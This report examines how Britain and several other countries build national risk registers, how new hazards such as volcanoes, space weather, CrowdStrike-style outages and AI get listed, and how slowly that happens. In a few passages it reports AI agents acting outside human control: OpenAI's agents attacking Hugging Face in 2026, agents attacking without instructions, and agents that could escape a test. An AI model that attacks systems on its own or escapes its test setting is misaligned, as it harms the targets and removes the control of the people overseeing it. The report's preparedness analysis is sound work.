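- In an "extreme" attack, the attackers use a new method against energy, telecommunications and transport. Countermeasures take weeks, or nobody finds them in time.

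The office writes a full scenario and scores it only for the major version. In the cyber scenario, a foreign organisation or state objects to something in Switzerland, such as the result of a referendum. Over about five months, attackers disrupt the media, then federal offices, then the financial sector. Most cash machines stop working, card terminals fail for two days, and the stock exchange closes for two days. The campaign ends when another country puts the criminal group behind it out of action.

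Experts then estimate twelve kinds of harm. For nine of them, each expert first writes down a figure alone, to reduce the influence of the others. The group then looks at the spread, and the people with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasoning. Everyone may revise their figure before the group agrees on a value. For the cyber attack, the experts expected no deaths and about a hundred injuries, mostly minor. Some 20,000 people on social assistance would need extra help for ten days. Direct damage and response costs would be about CHF 870 million, and lost economic output about CHF 1.7 billion.

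To add up such different kinds of harm, FOCP converts them into money. One day of assistance for one person counts as CHF 250, so helping the 20,000 people on social assistance for 10 days adds CHF 50 million. A death would count as CHF 7.4 million. For harms with no natural unit, such as a loss of trust in the authorities, experts choose a severity class to which FOCP has given a value in francs. In the cyber scenario, the two economic headings alone come to about CHF 2.6 billion.

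The Swiss office has experts rate the "plausibility" of a deliberate attack from 1 to 5, whereas its British counterpart estimates a probability. The Swiss office considers attackers too unpredictable and the cases too few for a probability estimate. The experts' score is the average of two ratings. One is for intent and ability, based on what the National Cyber Security Centre knows about possible attackers and on past attacks anywhere in the world. The other is for how feasible the attack would be, technically and operationally.

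FOCP's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) rates the cyber campaign "somewhat plausible", which means an average rating of 2 or 2.5. Individual attacks happen regularly, and the experts rated those "highly plausible". But they thought a combined campaign across several sectors would be very complex to carry out, and they had no concrete sign of a likely perpetrator.

AI could change this rating without having its own entry. The cyber file already lists AI as a source of new kinds of attack that do not yet have adequate defences. If experts raised the feasibility rating by two points because AI agents made a long campaign much easier to coordinate, the average would rise by one point and the campaign would become "quite plausible". But this method, like the British one, is poorly suited to AI agents that attack without instructions.

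BABS publishes the value that the experts agreed on but not their individual estimates, so readers cannot tell whether the group was nearly unanimous or deeply split. This may not matter much for a flood, but the spread of estimates could be the most informative part for a new hazard. BABS accepts that it should look at better ways to present uncertainty.

Switzerland also plots deliberate attacks on a separate chart from accidents and natural hazards, whereas Britain has put them all on one chart since 2019. Keeping them apart avoids turning a vague judgement into a precise percentage. But a plausibility score of 2 is not a frequency, so analysts cannot use it to calculate an average yearly loss. The public brochure ranks the ten greatest risks by yearly loss, with pandemics and power shortages at the top, and none is a deliberate attack. A technology that officials regard mainly as a weapon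 would be unlikely to make that list, however much damage it could do.

### The Dutch network

In Britain the department that owns a risk also assesses it. The Dutch government gives the assessment to a group of outside analysts, who wrote Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the government-wide analysis of risks to national security. The network has seven members:

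- RIVM, the national public health institute
- TNO, an applied research organisation
- Clingendael, an institute for international relations
- SEO, an economic research institute
- WODC, the research centre of the justice ministry
- AIVD, the civilian intelligence service
- MIVD, the military intelligence service

This arrangement could help avoid the kind of mistake Britain made over pandemics, when the department responsible for the risk also set its advisers' agendas. An economist or foreign policy specialist in the Dutch network has less reason to defend a health ministry's assumptions.

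The network is not fully independent, though. The government's National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissions the analysis, and three of the seven members are part of the government's security or justice system.

The Netherlands supplements its full risk analysis with a trend analysis. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the 2022 analysis and the security strategy that ministers based on it, which runs until 2029, are still the framework for the whole government. Between full analyses, the same network wrote *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), which identifies the main developments since 2022 and helps officials update how they carry out the strategy. Ministers can therefore respond to a new trend without repeating the full analysis. But that analysis dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out,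 and could remain the basis of Dutch policy for several more years.

In December 2024, the Dutch agencies AIVD, MIVD and NCTV published a separate document on AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). The title refers to threats that AI makes stronger, which is close to the British practice of asking how AI affects existing risks. The document covers the use of AI in war, the use of large language models by cyber attackers, and the country's dependence on big technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. Dependence is a different kind of danger from an attack or an accident, because a foreign supplier could withdraw a service that Dutch hospitals and ministries rely on.

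A separate analysis can be published as soon as it is finished, and this one has been of some use to ministers. The government referred to it when replying to advice on AI policy in the 2025–26 session, according to the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But a document about one technology cannot rank that technology's risks against those of floods or pandemics, and such ranking is the main purpose of a national risk analysis.

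### Norway, Ireland and New Zealand

Norway's civil protection directorate, DSB, publishes detailed accounts of imagined crises. Its 2019 collection had 25 scenarios, including a cyber attack on telecommunications networks, and none was about AI. Readers can follow each crisis step by step and object to particular assumptions. But with only 25 places, a new technology has to displace or outrank another hazard, whereas the Swiss catalogue can mention a hazard that nobody has yet analysed in depth.

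Ireland's list is broader and less technical. The Department of the Taoiseach, which serves the prime minister, has published a list of strategic risks in most years since 2014 and invites the public to comment on a draft. The list includes economic and social problems, such as the supply of housing, while officials assess civil emergencies separately. To add a technology, officials need to explain why it matters to the country, but not how many people would lose power or for how long. This makes the list easy to update, but it gives hospitals little help in deciding what to prepare for. Cyber security was already on the list when ransomware shut down the Irish health service's computers in May 2021.

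New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet keeps a national risk register largely inside government. This means officials can write more frankly about hostile states and the country's own weaknesses, subjects on which Blagden found British publications timid. But outside specialists cannot test the scenarios, and local planners without access have to rely on what the department chooses to tell them.

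### Comparisons across countries

In 2018, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, compared the national risk assessments of 20 members. Its study is useful background on how governments organise the work, but the OECD did not measure whether one design led to better preparation than another. The study also came out before large language models were in wide use.

Agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments copy one another's methods. The Swiss office built its method partly on British, Dutch, German and American assessments, and adapted its plausibility ratings from British and Singaporean ones. If several countries with related methods have no AI scenario, they may have inherited the same obstacle, so the omission doesn't show that each one looked at AI separately and decided the danger was small.

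European Union law has required member states since 2013 to assess their disaster risks and send the European Commission a summary, now every three years. The rule covers the Netherlands and Ireland, but not Switzerland or New Zealand. In 2025 the Commission's research centre published a study of current and emerging risks to Europe, which BABS lists among its sources. In March of that year the Commission announced a common risk and threat assessment for the whole EU, planned for the end of 2026. A regular duty to report makes it harder for a government to let its assessment lapse, as the US Department of Homeland Security did after 2015, but it does not require the government to include any particular technology.

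In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, made the more basic criticism that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, such as global catastrophes, and do not justify the assumptions behind their rankings. They used a set of example risks to show that the ranking can change with the period considered, the choice of scenario, the rule for comparing risks, and the discount rate, which is how much less a future harm counts than a present one.

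The Swiss decision to score only "major" events is one such assumption. A hazard's major version might cost CHF 3 billion and happen once a century, while its extreme version costs CHF 300 billion and happens once in a thousand years. The average annual loss would be CHF 30 million from the major version and CHF 300 million from the extreme one, so an analysis that scores only the major version would miss most of the expected loss. The office uses the same level of severity for every hazard to make them easier to compare. But this rule leaves out the most when a hazard's worst version is far worse than its ordinary one, as many specialists believe is true of AI.

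Boyd and Wilson found that the global catastrophes missing from registers deserve much more attention, even if analysts count only people alive today and discount future harm heavily. They wanted governments to discuss their assumptions with experts and the public, and proposed an interactive tool to help. But their conclusion depends on probabilities for disasters that have never happened, and officials find those figures hardest to defend. Emergency planners can also reply that a register is mainly for events they can respond to.

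Governments can prepare for AI risks without those figures, according to Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI website. They point out that AI has little history, that its abilities change quickly, and that tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use. They therefore present a guide that advises governments to reduce weak points, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as knowledge improves. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records is better off whether the chance of an AI-driven attack is 1% or 20%. This approach resembles the British practice of preparing for common consequences, but it does not help a minister decide how to divide spending between AI risks and flood defences.

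### Which differences are likely to matter

Switzerland's catalogue and Britain's register both named AI in 2023, although Britain had no list comparable to the Swiss watch list. The Swiss case therefore gives little support to the idea that a watch list lets a government mention a technology earlier because nobody has to agree on a scenario or a probability first. The Swiss list may still be useful because it commits the office to collecting information, and a rule for when to promote an item would make it more useful.

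Switzerland also provides the best-documented example of consultation among these countries. The office wrote its three new scenarios after feedback from a survey in 2021 and an information event in September 2022, and after talks with specialist agencies. But an energy shortage was threatening in the winter of 2022, and heavy rain and rockfalls later did serious damage in the Alps, so officials might have added all three anyway. None of them involved a new technology. A survey of people who work in civil protection can easily identify dangers they have seen, but it may miss one that only a few engineers understand.

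The case for outside analysts is mostly theoretical. They have less reason to protect a department's plans, but nobody has tested which hazards the Dutch system would have missed without its network. The five countries also differ in size, geography, law, secrecy and what they count as a risk, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of one feature. A better test would follow one country before and after it changed a single part of its method, and record which hazards it added and how its agencies responded.

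Even a good risk register may do little to improve preparedness. Norway's directorate had long treated a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country. In 2021, the official commission on Norway's response to Covid-19 concluded that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis but were not prepared for one.

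## Do new hazards enter because advisers warn or because something happens?

When officials have explained why they added a hazard to the British register, they have usually cited something that had already gone wrong. An Icelandic volcano grounded flights in 2010, and the next edition covered eruptions. A faulty software update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, and officials added "digital resilience failure" two years later. Advisers have had more visible influence on the register's scenarios and method than on the choice of hazards.

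The evidence is much better for some hazards than for others:

| Hazard | What came before | In the public register | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruptions | Eruption in Iceland, April 2010 | From 2012 | Officials cited the eruption |
| Severe space weather | Expert consultation and the same eruption | From 2012 | A minister credited the eruption |
| Malicious drones | Closure of Gatwick Airport, December 2018 | By 2023 | Order of events only |
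| Loss of satellite navigation | Government science review, January 2018 | By 2023 as a separate entry | Order of events only |
| Digital resilience failure | CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | From 2026 | Officials cited the outage |

### A volcano that nobody had considered

The Cabinet Office published its second register in March 2010 without mentioning volcanoes. A month later, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed 300 airports in 12 countries for about a week. The disruption affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion, according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland", although eruptions there are frequent.

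In the 2012 edition, the Cabinet Office added explosive volcanic eruptions, which produce mainly ash, as in 2010, and effusive eruptions, which produce lava and can release poisonous gas for months. Officials based the effusive scenario on the Laki eruption of 1783–84, which polluted the air across northern Europe and probably caused crop failures and thousands of extra deaths. They expected a modern repeat to close airspace for much longer than in 2010, and made it one of the country's four highest-priority risks.

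Geologists and meteorologists had a large influence in this case, but only after the ash cloud prompted the government to consult them. Officials then learned of a worse hazard than the ash cloud, which had just taken them by surprise.

Jennifer Cole, of the defence think tank RUSI, argued in *Striking a Balance Between Preparedness and Preparing a Response* that officials could have foreseen many of the eruption's effects, even if not the eruption itself. Snow had closed the Channel Tunnel and stranded travellers in 2009, and smoke from burning carcasses had polluted the air during the foot and mouth outbreak of 2001. A plan for large numbers of Britons stranded abroad would have been useful whatever the cause.

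The Lords committee also complained that the 2020 register still concentrated on Icelandic eruptions. After a disaster, officials can focus on the risk of the same thing happening again, although Iceland is the obvious place to start.

### Space weather and satellite navigation

Severe space weather also entered the public register in 2012. The National Audit Office and *Severe Space Weather Impacts on UK Critical National Infrastructure* (Rae, Watt and colleagues, 2025) date the listing to 2011. The dates differ because officials used the classified 2011 assessment to write the 2012 public edition, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012).

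No solar storm had recently done serious damage in Britain, so the evidence came from other countries or from long ago. The largest storm on record, the Carrington Event, was in 1859. A storm in 1989 cut off power across Quebec for nine hours, and another in 2003 put a satellite navigation aid for aircraft out of action for about a day. Officials worked with scientists, engineers and companies to assess what a storm as large as the Carrington Event would do to modern power grids and satellites.

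Cole considered this the only new category in two editions that officials had added before the harm occurred. The other new categories were volcanoes, social disruption and wildfires, which had all recently caused serious trouble.

A minister, Baroness Anderson, has since given a different account. She said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025), that the government had added space weather "in light of lessons from the 2010 Iceland volcanic eruptions". Both accounts could be true, because the ash cloud had shown that a rare natural event could disrupt modern systems far away, which may have made officials more willing to listen to solar scientists. But the answer is one sentence written thirteen years later, and it does not show whether the scientists would have succeeded without the volcano.

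The Royal Academy of Engineering published the best-known British review of how space weather affects engineered systems, the "Cannon report", in 2013. This was after the listing, so the review cannot have prompted it. If either influenced the other, the listing may have created demand for the review.

The loss of satellite navigation is a better candidate for a hazard added because advisers warned about it. The 2012 edition mentioned satellite navigation only as one of the services that a solar storm could interrupt. In January 2018 the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, reviewed the country's dependence on satellites for time and position and recommended assessing the loss of these signals as a separate risk. By 2023 the public register had an entry for it. But the 2023 edition was the first to include many risks that had previously appeared only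 in the classified assessment, so the date of the public entry is weak evidence of when or why officials acted.

Simon Harwood of Cranfield University questioned whether separate entries help. He told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) that an anti-satellite weapon and a solar storm could both disable GPS, with the same consequences for cash machines, card payments and the stock exchange. He wanted the government to spend less effort on lengthening the list and more on planning for the shared effects.

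The UK Government's register has not moved in that direction. In 2026 it has separate entries for severe space weather, accidental disruption to space services and deliberate disruption, each with an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 5–25%. Separate entries make sense for prevention, because forecasting solar storms does nothing to stop a hostile state. But a port that loses its satellite signal needs a backup whatever the cause.

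Listing space weather led to practical work. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), the Met Office can now warn of a geomagnetic storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, although it can estimate the intensity accurately only about half an hour before. But the report also found that responsibilities were still unclear and that the government had done little to test its response plans. It did not compare space weather with hazards listed after a disaster, so it is hard to say whether these gaps exist because Britain has had no recent space weather disaster.

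### Drones and the CrowdStrike outage

Reports of drones near the runway closed Gatwick Airport for long periods between 19 and 21 December 2018, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The public register had an entry on malicious drones by 2023. The closure probably contributed to that addition, but the government does not appear to have published its reasons for adding the entry. Officials may have assessed the risk in secret before the closure or soon after it.

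The record for the CrowdStrike outage is much clearer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cyber security company, sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published six months later, said in its foreword that the outage had revealed how widely technology failures affect essential services. That edition had no separate entry for such a failure. Officials added one in 2026, and the Cabinet Office said the entry built on lessons from the outage.

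An event like the July 2024 outage gives analysts evidence as well as a reason to act. They could see which services had stopped, how long repairs took and how far one supplier's mistake had spread. An adviser who had described the same failure in 2023 would have had to persuade them that each step was plausible. Scenarios need a lot of detail, so complacency is not the only reason for preferring past events.

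However, an event does not guarantee a new entry. The 2026 register has no entry for a cyber attack on a manufacturer, despite the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. Officials used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to improve their existing entry on a national power failure.

Not every recent addition has followed a named event. The 2026 guide attributes the entries on the criminal justice system and the gas network to a concern about sudden strain on essential services. The National Police Chiefs' Council named no past attack when it explained the new risk to police systems. Politics may also affect the timing. The government added interference in democracy to the register a week after announcing tougher checks on company donations and a cap on donations from overseas.

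### How advice reaches the people who write the list

New hazards usually enter a register through a government department, because departments are responsible for the risks. By 2012, officials and outside experts had identified about 80 scenarios that met the legal definition of an emergency. They kept about 40 others on a reserve list because those might meet it later.

Cole wrote that many risks stay on the reserve list until they happen, which gets them promoted to the register. If so, advice is often enough to get a hazard onto the reserve list but not onto the register. Nobody outside government can check how often advice was enough by itself, because the reserve list is classified. This probably makes advisers look less influential than they are, since the public sees disasters but not good memos from scientists to departments.

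Expert challenge panels usually join the process later. The 2026 guide says they include people from industry, local bodies, charities and academia, who review the risks alongside government specialists. The government hopes this mix will prevent groupthink, which the Covid-19 Inquiry partly blamed for the failures over pandemics. But a panel that reviews a department's scenario is better placed to correct it than to propose a different hazard.

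In 2021 many businesses had no part in the process. Of the business witnesses before the Lords committee, only the trade association UKHospitality had discussed risk with central government. Adam Marshall, who had led the British Chambers of Commerce, could not recall ever being invited to such a discussion. Leigh Pomlett, from the supply chain industry, had not heard of the government's risk register.

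Roger Hargreaves, who then ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the committee that officials limited participation because they could not "open the floodgates" to everybody with a passing interest in a risk. A small team would struggle to assess thousands of suggestions. That is a reason to sort suggestions, but it does not explain why officials missed the main trade bodies.

The chief scientific adviser has better access than most outsiders. The adviser's office and the Cabinet Office jointly wrote the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI. This route suits a technology whose risks nobody can yet score, but it does not by itself add an emergency scenario to the risk register.

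For terrorism, Britain has a body that receives the relevant intelligence, tracks changes and issues formal warnings that somebody must respond to. Suzanne Raine, a national security specialist at Cambridge, told the committee in 2021 that many other risks had no equivalent, a weakness that affects all these channels. Officials wrote papers and sent them to one another, she said, "but who decides when to do anything about any of it?"

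Her account helps explain why events have such an advantage over warnings. Ministers can easily put off a warning for another year, but they cannot ignore a closed airport. A formal warning system would reduce that advantage, provided warnings were rare enough for ministers to take each one seriously.

### Two reviews and what became of them

Two outside bodies examined the British method in 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering studied 17 examples of how organisations assess risk, from Shell's long-range scenarios to planning for the electricity grid, and made 13 recommendations. The Lords committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report, but this agreement committed it to very little.

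Later editions and announcements are a better guide to what changed:

| Recommendation | Made by | What has happened since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately but link them to acute ones | Academy | A separate analysis in July 2025, which risk owners must take into account | Adopted |
| Review risks when needed instead of on a fixed cycle | Academy | Officials can update or add a risk at any time | Adopted |
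| Set up a Cabinet-level committee on resilience | Lords | A single ministerial committee, set up in July 2024 | Adopted |
| Publish the assessment except where this would endanger national security | Lords | Many more public entries, but some details still withheld | Partly adopted |
| Assess risks over five years | Lords | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for attacks | Partly adopted |
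| Add a 15-year assessment for chronic, rare and very serious risks | Lords | A long-term analysis of chronic risks only | Partly adopted |
| Develop several scenarios for each risk | Both | Some published variations, but usually one scored scenario | Partly adopted |
| Include scenarios in which one emergency sets off others | Lords | Departments identify linked risks, but the register scores them singly | Partly adopted |
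| Publish an interactive website with the underlying data | Lords | A web version of the register | Partly adopted |
| Compare impact with vulnerability or preparedness | Both | The public chart still shows only likelihood and impact | Not adopted |
| Create an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Lords | The Cabinet Office and lead departments still run the system | Not adopted |

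The government has been more willing to change its procedures than to give up control. It published far more of the list and separated chronic risks from acute ones. But it did not create an independent body to audit departments, and the UK Government update to the Covid-19 Inquiry describes a system that still relies on lead departments. Work on emergencies that set off others is unfinished. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said policy makers were "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

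The Academy's review probably influenced the method, because the Cabinet Office commissioned it to improve the next assessment. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) states that the findings fed into changes to the assessment and the register. Sheffield employed Joan Cordiner, who led the review, so it had a reason to stress her influence, but several of the changes closely match the recommendations. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*, Paul Taylor, an Academy trustee, welcomed the government's progress.

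Influence is harder to assign where several bodies asked for the same thing. The Academy, the Lords and later the Covid-19 Inquiry all wanted more than one scenario for each risk. If the government eventually publishes multiple scenarios, each body could claim some of the credit. A comparison of the public documents would also miss any changes to the classified assessment. The Lords committee read a restricted version of that assessment, then suggested amendments to it in private meetings with two successive ministers.

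These were mainly reviews of the method. None of the Academy's 13 recommendations names a hazard to add, although the ninth calls for a better ability to identify and assess emerging risks. The government has since strengthened its monitoring of AI, but outsiders cannot tell how many other new technologies it has examined and rejected.

Cole's article contains a more specific warning. About seven years before Covid-19, she wrote that the pandemic influenza entry was too narrow and that the government could easily widen it to cover serious infectious disease in general. Her suggestion was public and reasonable, but officials made a similar change to the classified assessment only in 2022, after a coronavirus had killed many thousands of people.

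### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Outside groups have also pressed for particular risks to be added. The first of ten suggestions in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) was about AI. The think tank complained that AI was missing from the acute risks even though the government accepted that it had acute effects. It gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples. Three years later, AI still has no scored entry.

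The centre also objected to the 2.5% death rate in the pandemic scenario, which came from the 2011 influenza strategy. The government's own modelling group had warned in November 2018 that a higher rate "cannot be ruled out". The rate has not changed despite the centre's objection and the modelling group's warning.

The centre got what it wanted on chronic risks, for which it had requested a timely and thorough assessment. However, the government had already begun a separate process for them, and the Academy had recommended one. The centre may have added some pressure to this existing work.

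In September 2025 the centre proposed emergency powers for AI. According to Whittaker's summary, companies would have to report serious AI incidents, and in a crisis the government could demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The centre also wanted a national AI security strategy, modelled on the one for biological security.

In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, ministers began to consider how companies could report near misses. The centre had asked for incident reporting more than a year earlier. The timing suggests that the attack mattered more than the centre's report. But a government that has to act quickly needs ideas that somebody has already worked out, and the centre had supplied some. Without internal documents, nobody can say whether officials used the centre's ideas.

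### MPs and dependence on foreign technology

On 22 April 2026 the MP Siân Berry (2026) and three colleagues asked the government to list a different digital risk, that a foreign state could use its own laws to make a technology company cut off British customers, interfere with their systems or spy on them. The MPs pointed out that Parliament had already debated such a danger in the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and that the government had acted on it. They argued that the same reasoning applied to suppliers from other countries, including the United States.

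In their letter, the MPs anticipated that officials might say the existing entries on cyber attacks cover the consequences. An organisation can often recover from an ordinary cyber attack by switching to a backup, but the same order could cut off a backup from the same country. Planners would need a supplier elsewhere, or software they could run themselves. The MPs noted that France was moving senior civil servants to such software and that the German armed forces had adopted a system called OpenDesk.

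This is a good argument under the Cabinet Office's own rule, which allows another scenario when a risk needs significantly different planning. The MPs also rejected the idea that the problem was only chronic. Dependence builds over years, but a foreign government could order a company to end its service in a day.

The MPs asked for explicit entries on this kind of interference, a national debate about digital dependence, and publication of the full analysis behind the chronic technology risks. The edition published twelve weeks later had new entries on disruption to data infrastructure, but the guide to it mentions none on foreign legal powers.

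Much of the new edition was probably settled before the MPs wrote, since the National Police Chiefs' Council already knew about the new police risk five days after their letter. The edition therefore does not show that ministers considered the MPs' request and turned it down. The police would have to deal with the emergency themselves and were already in contact with the officials assessing it, while the MPs were writing from outside that process. The next edition will be better evidence of whether the letter had any effect.

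### ControlAI's campaign

The campaign group ControlAI has much wider support in Parliament. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 British lawmakers backed its call for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the campaign, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed it.

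Ahmed's article appeared on 30 July 2026, sixteen days after the latest register, so the support he describes cannot be assumed to have influenced that edition. Berger welcomed the new prime minister's decision to appoint an AI minister who attends Cabinet, but the article gives no evidence that the campaign caused the appointment.

The campaign also asks for recognition of superintelligence as a threat, which is different from a register entry. A minister could give that recognition in a speech without saying how many people would lose power or which department would respond. That might persuade a department to start a scenario, but officials would still have to write it. Campaigners who want a register entry might do better to draft a scenario themselves and take it to a department that could take responsibility for it.

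Even the attack on Hugging Face attracted less attention than Berger expected. She told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll through her news to find it. The government seems more likely to act on an event when millions of people have felt its effects, as in April 2010 and July 2024.

### Advisers with other interests

The people who know most about a new technology often work for the companies that sell it. In her September 2026 letter asking about Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, also raised the case of Matt Clifford (House of Commons). Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair.

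Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions). She asked for an answer by 18 September.

She asked about ARIA's independence and its public money. The letter does not allege that Clifford influenced the risk register, and there is no public evidence that he did. But the officials who compile the register face a similar problem whenever they need advice on AI. An employee of an AI company may know better than any official how an agent could escape from a test, but might also play down a risk that could lead to regulation, or emphasise one that makes the company's products look powerful or its competitors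 look careless.

Excluding people from the industry would make a panel more independent, but the panel could easily miss how the technology fails in practice. Harwood suggested to the Lords committee that fear of conflicts of interest might be one reason the government consulted business so little.

Disclosure is an easy but partial remedy. Before he questioned Ed Butler of the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re in January 2021, Lord Browne told the committee that he was working with the company on a conference, so readers of the transcript can take this into account. The 2026 guide lists the sectors the challenge panels draw on, but its description of the panels includes neither their members' names nor their interests. Publishing both would let outsiders see who had advised on a scenario and who might gain from it.

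## How long does listing take, and can registers keep pace with AI?

The UK government has published ten editions of its register since August 2008, on average two years apart. The latest gap was 18 months. At the rate the AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete grows about twelvefold in that time. But officials can revise the classified assessment between editions, and governments have faster ways to deal with urgent dangers, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the register is too slow.

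### Measuring the delay

The listing delay is the time from a hazard's first public demonstration to either its first mention in a register's text or its first scored entry. The two can be years apart, because a scored entry requires much more evidence than a mention.

| Hazard | Starting event | Delay to first mention | Delay to first scored entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of widely used software | CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | 6 months | 24 months |
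| Volcanic eruptions | Eruption in Iceland, April 2010 | About 21 months | About 21 months |
| Cyber attack on health care | WannaCry, May 2017 | A general cyber entry already existed | About 74 months |
| AI | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months | No entry after 48 months |

For AI there is also an intermediate date, 8 July 2025, when the UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, with its unscored chapter on AI. This was 31 months after ChatGPT came out.

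The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date, and a critic and a defender of the government could each choose an accurate date that suits their case. ChatGPT's release is a convenient starting point because it introduced millions of people to a capable language model, but it was not an emergency. The US intelligence agencies had already given AI its own heading in February 2016, and the British register first mentioned it seven and a half years after that. For the narrower danger of AI agents acting outside human control, a fairer starting point is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes the delay only about five months so far.

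Listing time is best measured from the first event that resembles the emergency an entry would describe. The CrowdStrike outage gives the clearest measurement, because it happened on a known day and officials cited it when they added the entry, but it is only one case.

The end date is also uncertain, because officials can list a hazard in the classified assessment first, as they did with the cyber attack on police systems. The delays in the table are therefore upper limits, and the true delay for WannaCry may be years shorter.

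### The ten editions

| Edition | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|
| August 2008 | – |
| March 2010 | 19 |
| Early 2012 | About 22 |
| July 2013 | About 18 |
| March 2015 | 20 |
| September 2017 | 30 |
| December 2020 | 39 |
| August 2023 | 32 |
| January 2025 | 17 |
| July 2026 | 18 |

The UK Government did not publish a further edition in August 2025. As of June 2026, its page for the 2025 register lists only the original publication on 16 January 2025.

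The gaps between editions grew from 2015 to 2020 and have since returned to roughly their early length. An emergency on a random day between the first edition and the latest would have come, on average, about 13 months before the next edition. This is more than half the average gap because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

Waiting for a new edition explains only part of the delay. For example, officials mentioned the CrowdStrike outage in the 2025 register but did not add an entry until the next edition.

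The UK Government says it updates the register "at appropriate intervals", so local planners have no date to work towards. If the gap is again 18 months, the next edition will appear in January 2028. A scored entry prompted by the attack on Hugging Face would then appear about a year and a half after the attack, which would be quick by past standards.

### What "dynamic" means

Until recently, officials produced a complete classified assessment every two or three years, with versions in 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2022. In January 2025 the UK Government announced that the assessment had become "dynamic", with officials reassessing risks more regularly. Each edition of the register would use the latest information available at publication. That July, the Cabinet Office (2025) made continuous assessment of the country's resilience the first objective of its Resilience Action Plan.

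In 2025 the government also merged its long-term resilience unit with its crisis management unit to form the COBR Directorate, named after the government's emergency committee. According to the Cabinet Office, the directorate monitors risks continuously and decides which ones need preparations first. The merger should help new hazards reach the list, because the people who respond to unfamiliar emergencies are now in the same organisation as those who maintain the assessment.

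Counting the changes in the two editions published under the new process is one way to test it. The 2026 edition lists 95 risks. By the government's count, it added seven and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, so the 2025 edition must have had 89, the same number as in 2023. The 2025 edition, the first "dynamic" one, therefore brought no net increase, although officials changed some scores.

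The 2026 edition changed more. About one entry in fourteen is new, and the impact rating for losing the water supply rose from 1 to 5. The count of new entries is slightly uncertain because official descriptions of the seven additions differ. The Cabinet Office includes the cyber attack on police systems, while the UK Government guide lists seven others. Officials may count the police attack as a version of the general cyber risk.

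All of these changes reached the public on the same day, 14 July 2026. Analysts may have realised months earlier that losing the water supply would be catastrophic, but until that day a business relying on the public register would still have read that the impact was "minor". The police entry is good evidence that officials now revise the classified list between editions. The public register still works much as it did before, even though officials could correct its web version one page at a time.

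### Twelvefold in 18 months

In September 2026, while telling Parliament about the summer's incidents, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He added that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

The figure comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. AISI gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a security weakness. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to work out the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

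If this length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. The result depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time one uses:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate in November 2025 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| 5 months | Narayan's rounded figure | 12-fold | 28-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate in February 2026 | 14-fold | 34-fold |
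| 4.2 months | Software tasks tested by METR, a research non-profit | 20-fold | 53-fold |

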